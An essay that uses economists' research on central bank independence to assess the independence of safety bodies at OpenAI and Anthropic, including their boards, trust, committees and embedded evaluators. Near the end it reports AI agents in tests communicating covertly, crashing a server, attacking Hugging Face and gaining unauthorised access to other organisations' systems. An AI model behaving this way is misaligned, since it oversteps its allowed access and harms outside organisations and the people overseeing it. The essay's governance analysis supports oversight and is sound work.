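Argentina's law gave its central bank governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues therefore counted how often each country changed its governor. The rate ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina. No rich country had a rate above 0.20, or one change every five years, but more than half of the developing countries did. The term length set by law explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover, even after allowing for differences between decades.

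Cukierman and colleagues suggest that turnover above about 0.20 to 0.25 changes a year is a sign of dependence, because governors then tend to leave office sooner than the politicians who appoint them. A low rate is harder to interpret, since governments have no reason to fire a governor who does what they want. Cukierman and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the lowest rates, including those of Iceland and Britain.

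Timing helps separate political dismissals from ordinary departures. *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (Cukierman and Webb, 1995) counts how often a country replaced its governor within six months of a change of government. It finds that governors were more likely to leave in those months than at other times, and that such departures were more common in developing countries. But this measure also misses a governor who keeps the job by obeying each new government.

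Asking people who know the bank can reveal some of what turnover misses. Cukierman and colleagues sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists at central banks and got usable answers for 23 countries. It asked, among other things, who won when the bank and the government disagreed, and how tight the limits on lending were in practice. West Germany scored 1, the maximum. Italy scored 0.73, although its law scored only 0.25, while Ethiopia scored 0.13 and its law 0.40. However, the respondents knew their countries' inflation records and may have rated a bank as independent partly because inflation was low.

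For *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021), Carola Binder instead searched the country reports of two business intelligence firms for signs that politicians were pressuring the central bank. Her data cover 118 central banks from 2010 onwards. In an average year, about a tenth of them reportedly faced pressure, nearly always for looser policy, and strong legal protection did not prevent it. Inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure. Her method can find only pressure that somebody noticed and reported, so it misses cases where a bank gives in to private pressure.

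Thomas Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses presidents' archived schedules to count their meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. There were about 800, including 160 under Richard Nixon but only six under Bill Clinton. Not every meeting involves pressure, so Drechsel started with Nixon's campaign to get Arthur Burns to loosen policy before the 1972 election, when historians know that Nixon did apply pressure. He worked out which movements in contacts, interest rates and prices were typical of pressure in that episode, then looked for similar movements in other years. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's eventually raises the price level by about 8% without increasing output.

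That is a large effect, but it depends heavily on one president. The comparison between Nixon and Clinton is informative even without the statistical model, because the Federal Reserve's main legal protections were the same under both. A score based on the law would not reflect the difference in how the two presidents treated the Fed.

### What the scores predict

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that those with less independent central banks had higher and more variable inflation. It found little sign that independence affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Its well-known chart uses average inflation from 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

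The result for average growth fits the one-period model. The result for variability is more surprising, because in Rogoff's model output varies more under a hawkish central banker. Perhaps the banks in this sample were not very hawkish, or perhaps politicians who controlled interest rates added shocks before elections. A sample of sixteen countries is too small to test these explanations.

Cukierman and colleagues had 79 observations for rich countries, each covering one country in one period of about a decade. Their estimates imply that moving from Japan's legal score in the 1980s to West Germany's would lower inflation by about three percentage points. But both countries had inflation of about 3% in that decade. Cukierman and colleagues point out that Japan's finance ministry, which strongly influenced the central bank, was unusually opposed to inflation.

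Within the legal score, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result, and the governor's protections, policy-making powers and objectives made no significant contribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* also concludes that low inflation in industrial countries is closely related to the ability to refuse to finance budget deficits, but it includes the priority given to price stability as well. Both findings make it hard to attribute low inflation to the features people usually associate with independence, such as a long term for the governor.

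A plausible reason is that when a government can make the central bank lend to it, the new money pushes up prices even if the governor does not cut interest rates. But Cukierman and colleagues found no significant link between the legal score and the growth of central bank credit to the government, even in rich countries. We would expect that link if lending limits lower inflation by restricting credit. Countries with strict limits may simply have had governments that did not want to borrow from the bank.

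In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation. The median score was almost the same as in rich countries (0.34, compared with 0.33), and some of the highest inflation rates occurred in countries with above-average scores, such as Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua. But the turnover of governors was a strong predictor. The estimates imply that if a country with 11% inflation began changing its governor every two and a half years instead of every five, its inflation would be about 18%.

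When Cukierman and colleagues tested the legal score, governor turnover and the questionnaire together for 22 countries in the 1980s, turnover and the questionnaire both helped to predict inflation, while the legal score added nothing. Turnover and the questionnaire are closer to real independence, but inflation can also affect them more easily. A government may fire its governor because prices are out of control. They found that high turnover in one decade predicted high inflation in the next, and that high inflation also predicted high turnover. They describe this as a vicious circle in which inflation damages the bank's standing and a weaker bank allows more inflation.

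Later studies still disagree about where legal independence predicts inflation. Nagel cites two recent papers that divide countries into advanced and developing economies. Ryszard Kokoszczyński and Joanna Mackiewicz-Łyziak found a significant relationship only in developing economies, while Lim found one only in advanced economies. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan allowed the effect to vary by country and found it significant in only a minority of more than 100 countries.

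In Garriga's data, which cover 186 countries from 1971 to 2022, a higher score for legal independence is associated with lower inflation the following year. She finds the same relationship using three earlier datasets. She presents this as a check on her coding, not as an estimate of cause and effect. Her caution is justified, because her similar comparison for unemployment depends on the sample. More independence is associated with lower unemployment in her full sample, but the relationship is much weaker or disappears when she restricts her data to the countries and years that other researchers covered.

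### Whether independence is the cause

Adam Posen objected that countries do not receive independent central banks at random. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argues that the financial sector produces both independence and low inflation. Banks lend money that borrowers repay years later, so they lose from surprise inflation and lobby against it. Where banks are influential, this lobbying leads politicians to grant the central bank independence, leave it alone afterwards and keep inflation low. Without influential banks, no one defends a law that declares the central bank independent.

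A made-up example shows how misleading the correlation could be. Suppose that ten countries have a strong anti-inflation lobby and inflation of 3%, while ten others have a weak lobby and inflation of 9%. Suppose also that independence has no effect on inflation, but eight countries in the first group have independent central banks and only two in the second do. Average inflation is then 4.2% in countries with independent banks and 7.8% in the others. That gap of 3.6 points is about as large as the difference that Cukierman and colleagues' estimates imply between West Germany and Japan.

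Posen tried to measure the lobby directly, using features such as the structure of the banking system and the number of political parties. Once he included this measure, independence no longer helped to predict inflation. His measure is open to dispute because he counted a federal constitution as making the lobby more effective, but federalism could also affect inflation in other ways. De Haan and Gert Jan van 't Hag published a critical test of his argument the same year.

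In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared countries' average inflation from 1973 to 1994, controlling for other possible causes, including openness to trade, political instability, public debt and earlier inflation. Independence then explained little of the variation in inflation. Openness and the government's need for revenue mattered more. In an economy that imports a lot, surprise inflation weakens the currency and quickly makes imports more expensive, so the government has less to gain from it. A government that struggles to collect taxes has more reason to create money.

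Some of these controls may hide a real effect of independence. West Germany's central bank law dates from 1957, so if the law lowered inflation, it had already done so before 1973. Controlling for earlier inflation would then remove part of the effect that Campillo and Miron were trying to measure. Even so, their result makes it hard to claim that the simple correlation measures the effect of independence on inflation.

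Reforms offer a better test, because a country's banks, trade and attitudes to inflation usually change more slowly than its laws. But Garriga counts 142 reforms in the 1990s, more than in any other decade, and inflation fell in many countries during those years. If, for example, inflation fell from 12% to 4% in countries that reformed and from 11% to 5% in those that did not, the reforms could account for at most two points of the eight-point fall.

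Nagel describes several attempts to deal with this problem. Itai Agur found that in advanced economies, reforms came before falls in inflation, and falls in inflation did not predict reforms. This is evidence against the idea that governments grant independence only after they have brought inflation down. It does not rule out Posen's explanation, because a lobby that was growing stronger could have led to the reform first and lower inflation later.

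Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade found that greater independence lowered inflation. They used instrumental variables, a method that considers only the differences in independence that can be traced to some outside factor. The method works only if that factor affects inflation solely through independence, which is hard to establish for something as broad as a country's political institutions.

Nagel concludes that the effect often shrinks when researchers allow for these problems but remains significant in most of the careful studies. He heads Germany's central bank, so he has an interest in this conclusion, though he also reports the results that go against it. I put more weight on the direction of the effect than on any estimate of its size.

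The effect of a reform also seems to depend on how tightly a country already constrains its politicians. Reforms reduced inflation in countries with moderate constraints, but did little where constraints were strong or weak. Perhaps strongly constrained governments were already behaving well, and weakly constrained ones could ignore the new law. Where reforms did reduce inflation, government spending tended to rise, so politicians who could no longer use monetary policy to favour their supporters may have used spending instead.

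### What the law can do by itself

Governments rarely change a central bank's legal independence without changing other things too, so the law's effect on inflation is hard to isolate. For rich countries, the original estimates suggest that a very large increase in legal independence might lower inflation by about three percentage points. Some of that reduction probably comes from lobbies, trade and public attitudes rather than the law. For poorer countries, the early data show no effect, and later results conflict.

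Inflation can also be low with little legal independence. Belgium had a legal score of only 0.17 in the 1980s but inflation of about 5%, because it tied its currency to a more stable one. Legal independence also guarantees little if governments control who applies the law. Nagel cites research by Vasso Ioannidou and colleagues, who argue that legal independence has increased since 1980 while appointments of governors have become more political. They find that these appointments weaken the link between legal independence and low inflation.

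Kohn argues that independence rests on norms as well as laws, including the norm that a government does not dismiss officials for disagreeing with it. This fits the evidence on turnover. A norm is hard to create by writing it down, but the law can make violations more obvious. When a governor with a fixed eight-year term leaves after one year, everyone can see that something unusual has happened and ask the government to explain.

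The result for lending limits, if it holds up, suggests that it matters what a law restricts. A limit on lending prohibits a specific government action, and an auditor can check whether the government has complied. A long term of office only makes it easier for a governor to refuse the government's requests. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a lending limit would be a technical control that prevents a launch without the safety authority's approval, and a high score for the authority's charter would be weak evidence that such a control existed.

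## How independent developers' own safety bodies are

Most of the questions economists ask about central bank laws also apply to a safety authority inside an AI developer. OpenAI has two bodies that might count as such an authority, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is a small group of directors who can stop a release. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

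### A checklist for a safety authority

Eight questions cover the main protections:

- Who appoints its members? The executives who want to launch should not be able to choose them alone.
- How long do members serve? A term should outlast several launches, and the executives should not decide whether to renew it.
- Who can dismiss them, and on what grounds? Blocking a launch in good faith should not be one.
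- Who has the final say on a launch?
- Who controls its money, staff and computing time?
- What can it find out without relying on the executives?
- Do its members gain from a launch?
- Who can change its mandate?

The questions about information and financial gain matter more here than for a central bank, which can read public inflation figures and has no product to sell. A simple total would be misleading, because a body that lacked only the final say would score 7 out of 8 but be unable to stop anything.

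### Caputo's proposal

Caputo took his model from American independent agencies. The Federal Reserve, for example, funds itself with interest from the government securities it owns, so it does not have to ask Congress for money. He argued in 2024 that AI companies need similar protections for both the board and the staff who test models, because a board can act only on the dangers it hears about.

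At OpenAI, a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and the membership rotated every year. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it learned about dangers from people the chief executive had chosen. Suppose the team recognised 70% of real dangers and the group passed on 70% of those. Even if nobody lied, the board would hear about only 49% of the real dangers.

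Caputo wanted both bodies to report directly to the board, in addition to having the protection from removal, ratified appointments and separate fund described earlier. He thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind could create similar structures. He conceded that this would slow decisions and divert resources from useful products, and that American courts had been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons. He also thought democratic regulation would still be necessary, and better than anything a company could set up for itself.

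His proposal has some gaps. Ratification helps only if the board is independent of the executives. A fund can secure salaries, but testers also need access to the company's computers and unreleased models. Protecting individuals from dismissal would not stop a company from disbanding their whole team, as OpenAI reportedly did with the Preparedness Team in 2026, although OpenAI disputes this.

### What the governing documents provide

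The table applies the checklist to the published terms. "Not specified" means the terms do not cover the point. Entries marked 2024 come from Caputo's description of OpenAI's framework at the time. OpenAI has since revised the framework.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
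| Appointment | Drawn from the nonprofit's board | Company leaders, after consulting the board (2024) | Not specified | Trustees elect their successors |
| Term | Not specified | Membership rotates yearly (2024) | Not specified | One year |
| Protection from dismissal | Not specified | None listed (2024) | Not specified | Not public |
| Final say on a launch | Can halt a release | Advises; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Decides with the chief executive | Must approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' risks |
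| Budget and staff | The company must supply them; no dedicated staff known | No separate fund (2024) | No separate fund | Not public |
| Information | Briefings from leaders; the chair can attend company board meetings | Test results from safety staff | Full internal risk reports | Regular briefings; can demand an outside review |
| Financial interest | At least one founding member runs a customer of OpenAI | Not specified | No ban on owning shares | None in the company |
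| Changes to its mandate | Attorneys general get notice of major governance changes | OpenAI | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | For its role in launches, the board, after consulting the trust |

None of the four safety bodies has both power over ordinary launches and strong protection from the people who want to launch. OpenAI's committee comes closest, because it can halt a release and the company's executives do not sit on it.

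OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the weakest position. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, can reject its advice. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The newer Frontier Governance Framework does not give the group this responsibility, so OpenAI might be able to stop consulting it without breaking California's law.

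Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more power. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy a model, which suggests that the officer can refuse. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between the two, and it does not prevent the chief executive from replacing the officer.

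The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports that staff have broken it. A central bank governor with similar duties would help write the law governing the bank, set interest rates and investigate complaints about both.

Anthropic has added some checks on the officer. Staff can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. These checks make it harder for the officer to hide a bad decision, but they do little to help the officer refuse a launch that the chief executive supports.

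The trust is better protected than the Safety Advisory Group but has less power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Their one-year terms would score low on an index of central bank independence, but this matters less than it would for the Safety Advisory Group because the other trustees, not the executives, decide whether to renew a trustee's term.

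In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a risk report, and a veto over who carries it out. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. An outside review gives the trust information that the executives do not control, but it may arrive late. The chief executive and the officer approve a risk report before the trust receives it. The reviewers get the report within a week of the trust receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, by which time the model may already be in use.

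The board can also take these rights away, since changes to the policy need only be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The trust's protection is that it elects most of the board. But unlike a central bank that sets interest rates itself, the trust has no direct vote on an ordinary launch. To stop one, it would have to persuade its directors to overrule the executives, or replace them with directors who would.

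It isn't clear that a launch would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on a launch. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

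### OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general

OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee that year. The committee and the full board could delay a release until the company dealt with their safety concerns.

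OpenAI also announced that the committee would approve a new framework for deciding when models were ready to launch. If that included the Preparedness Framework, the committee shares responsibility for the fact that there was no standard for Critical models when Astra reached that level in 2026.

The committee's legal position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected to the change, and they set conditions for not doing so. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

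- The committee belongs to the foundation, not the company, and can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
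- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

The committee can overrule OpenAI's thresholds and decide that a model is too dangerous even if the framework would allow the launch. This gives it some goal independence, which the Bank of England lacks.

In O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most...*, Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements mainly made those powers harder to remove. Before that, OpenAI could have changed the committee's role much as Anthropic's board can change its safety policy. OpenAI now answers to two public officials who have no stake in a launch. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

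Not For Private Gain notes that the committee's right to approve or refuse OpenAI's actions rests on a contract that the company has not published. OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. A narrow definition could leave the committee with much less power than the announcements by the attorneys general suggest.

### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models "many other times". He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

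This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives propose. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. It could describe a three-day delay over missing paperwork or a three-month delay over a dangerous ability. The lack of pushback could mean that the executives respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

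Most of the people who oversee OpenAI for the foundation also sit on the company's board. When Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter sat on both boards. The campaign found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two, who had joined in July, run banks or financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The chatbot platform of D'Angelo's company, Quora, is also a major customer.

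In November 2025, all three of Kolter's colleagues on the committee also sat on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority vote and its membership has not changed, Kolter would need the support of at least two of these directors to halt a release.

The law requires these directors to put the mission first when they decide on safety. That is a better rule than most companies have, but directors who also discuss sales targets may find it hard to ignore them when they make safety decisions. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

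On 9 September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He is not on the company's board, but he can observe its meetings. His appointment met the attorneys general's deadline several weeks early. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. But Kolter now has at least one colleague on the foundation's board who has no duties to the company's shareholders.

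Even directors who serve only the foundation have a reason to care about OpenAI's value. Not For Private Gain valued the foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion. If a long delay lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned to spend in the year from March 2026. Requiring directors to consider only the mission does not fully solve this problem, because they could argue the money would also serve the mission.

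The committee's lack of staff may be a more immediate weakness. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, mainly to give out grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. The agreements oblige the company to give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the contract with the details is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders do not know about.

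### What the committee knew in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident tested whether news of a serious problem would reach the committee in time. OpenAI had several warnings. In May, staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating with each other, but did not understand how much it mattered. On 27 June, investigators traced suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests after three days. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

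Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee heard about any of these warnings. If it did not, it could not use its power to demand safeguards when that power was most needed. If it did, it either let the tests continue or asked for changes that failed to prevent the attack. Better reporting would help in the first case but would do little in the second, where the committee knew of the warnings and misjudged the danger.

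The warnings were less obvious at the time than in hindsight, and a well-staffed committee might also have missed them. But a committee that depends on briefings from the company's leaders cannot learn about something the leaders have not noticed. This supports Caputo's argument that independence on the board is not enough. It would help the committee to have a few staff of its own who could read incident records directly. OpenAI could also require its engineers to notify the chair whenever a model gets out of a test environment, even if no one thinks it is serious.

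The incident also shows the limits of the committee's power over launches, because OpenAI was testing these models, not releasing them. The Delaware terms also let the committee oversee safety practices during development, so it could have insisted that OpenAI run its monitors on such tests. There is no public record of whether it ever raised the subject.

OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. That is a reasonable job for the committee, but it would also have to judge its own performance. California's attorney general, who has no such conflict, is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers those incidents less serious. So Anthropic's trust also faces the question of what it knew and when.

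### Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing

The trust kept its main power when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), explains that the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, the same number as before.

Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of the other three directors and investors with preferred shares elected the third, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Now Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of these three directors. Outside investors cannot outvote them, however many shares they buy.

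This protects Anthropic from shareholders who might want faster launches. But the co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board. The equivalent in monetary policy would be to protect the government from voters while leaving it in charge of interest rates. The Responsible Scaling Officer gains little from the arrangement, and any shares the officer owns now have a market price that moves with news about each launch.

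Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee of two directors whom the trust elected. This committee might become a counterpart to OpenAI's, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not mention it or give it any role in launches.

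The trust's right to elect a majority of the board is useful only if it fills its seats. In early October, one of its four seats was vacant, according to loops. The trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. While the seat was vacant, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three on any decision, including a launch.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

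Changing the structure would require agreement from several parties, so the trust is more secure than the officer. Exactly how much more secure is unclear, because the agreement that governs the trust is not public. Outsiders cannot check on what grounds a trustee could be removed, whether the trust has money for its own staff, or how large a majority of shareholders could dissolve it. Anthropic's policy also does not require the company to publish the trust's opinion of a launch, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust agreed or objected and was overruled.

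## Minutes, dissents and published reasons

On the day of each interest rate decision, the Bank of England publishes how each committee member voted, whereas outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's trust objected to a launch. Unelected officials set the rate, so Parliament and the public expect them to explain themselves. The same would be true of a safety authority, especially one that blocked profitable launches or approved risky ones.

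### How central banks explain themselves

The Bank of England publishes the minutes of each rate-setting meeting with the decision. The minutes list each member's vote by name, and since November 2025 each member has also explained their vote in a separate paragraph. Four times a year the Bank also publishes a Monetary Policy Report, formerly called the Inflation Report, with its forecasts and the reasoning behind them. Members of Parliament question the governor and other committee members at public hearings.

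Other central banks reveal less, or do so later. The Federal Reserve names the voters in its statement on the day of the decision, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. The European Central Bank publishes an account of each meeting after about four weeks but does not attribute votes, partly to protect the governors of national central banks from pressure at home.

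If British inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why it missed the target, what the committee is doing about it and when inflation should return to the target. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor writes again. Mervyn King wrote the first of these letters in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1%.

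The Chancellor publishes a reply, but to change the interest rate the Treasury would have to use its emergency power under the 1998 Act. Having to explain a decision is different from being overruled. If executives could reverse a safety authority's refusal whenever they found its reasons unconvincing, the authority would only be an adviser, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. An authority that explains a final decision keeps its power, but its members know that others will remember their reasons when their terms come up for renewal.

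### What publicity does to a discussion

For years, Federal Reserve staff taped the meetings of its rate-setting committee to help them write the minutes. Most members did not know the staff also kept typed transcripts. They found out in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew their words would be published.

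Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to check whether each member at each meeting voiced disagreement with the interest rate that chairman Alan Greenspan proposed. Members became less likely to do so after 1993. Ellen Meade had earlier counted disagreements over the same years and found that members voiced them about 30% of the time but formally dissented in only 7.5% of votes, so a record of the votes alone would have omitted about three quarters of the disagreement.

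A comparison of the years before and after 1993 could also pick up other changes, such as a calmer economy or Greenspan's growing prestige. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with this by comparing newer members with experienced ones. Newer members' reputations are less established, so publicity should affect them more, whereas a calmer economy should affect everyone. Hansen and colleagues used software to identify the topics members discussed in the 149 meetings of Greenspan's chairmanship.

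After 1993, newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the economy. But when it discussed what to do, they joined in less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. Hansen and colleagues also found that newer members gained influence over what other members talked about later, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. This doesn't show whether the committee set better interest rates.

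Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, proposed a compromise in his 2014 review of the Bank of England's practices. The Bank would keep transcripts of the meeting where members state their views and vote, but not of the earlier meeting where they argue. The Bank adopted this and publishes the transcripts after eight years. The compromise would also suit a safety authority, because some of its members may hope to work for the developer later, which gives them even more reason to watch what they say on the record.

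### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest thing in AI to a central bank's inflation report. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, each report describes how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, how they performed in tests, what safeguards are in place and what risk remains. Anthropic must disclose where its safeguards departed from those described in the previous report. It must also discuss whether its decisions between reports to use new models internally still look reasonable.

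Anthropic's August 2026 report made a significant correction to its February report, which had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on those platforms. The company raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low", and warned that other problems like this one had become more likely. Because the February report was public, outsiders could see the mistake, but only after Anthropic found and disclosed it.

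Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each launch. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. But if it decides to use a model internally just after one report's cut-off date, its account of how it made that decision could take up to seven months to appear. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions together, and the policy does not require them to record any disagreement.

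Anthropic can redact the public version to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, or for other reasons, since this list is not exhaustive. It has to mark each redaction and tries to justify it briefly. A full outside review, in which reviewers have 30 days to comment, is mandatory only if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
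- The redactions remove something that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that this is the case.

Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, so its next report, due by about mid-February 2027, could be the first to require such a review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used its right to request a review for the August report.

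METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they kept their conclusions after hearing its comments. METR had better terms for the review of automated research, because although Anthropic could redact confidential information, METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

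These reviewers are willing to criticize the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But their reviews of the August report appeared 97 and 113 days after its cut-off date of 15 July. OpenAI launched Astra only 27 days after its first warning about it, so a review that takes three months can usually influence only the next decision.

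### OpenAI's committee and its embedded assessors

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee keeps its proceedings confidential. Outsiders know about its two formal requests for delays only because its chair testified in a lawsuit. OpenAI has also controlled what outside evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results.

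In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pilots the company announced in November are more limited. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

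Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a procedure for disputes over access or redactions. Transluce first raises a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. Access to the committee is an advantage over an ordinary evaluation contract, because the committee can halt a release.

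OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides the computing power and approves the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's part in the programme looks more like contract work.

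OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may reveal the refusal. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the committee will receive its full report. This restriction is serious because the Hugging Face incident began in internal testing.

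In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others had asked for much more. They wanted a time limit on redaction, and they wanted assessors to have the same access as senior staff who do similar work, unfiltered communication with the board, and protection from retaliation. The pilots clearly fall short on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

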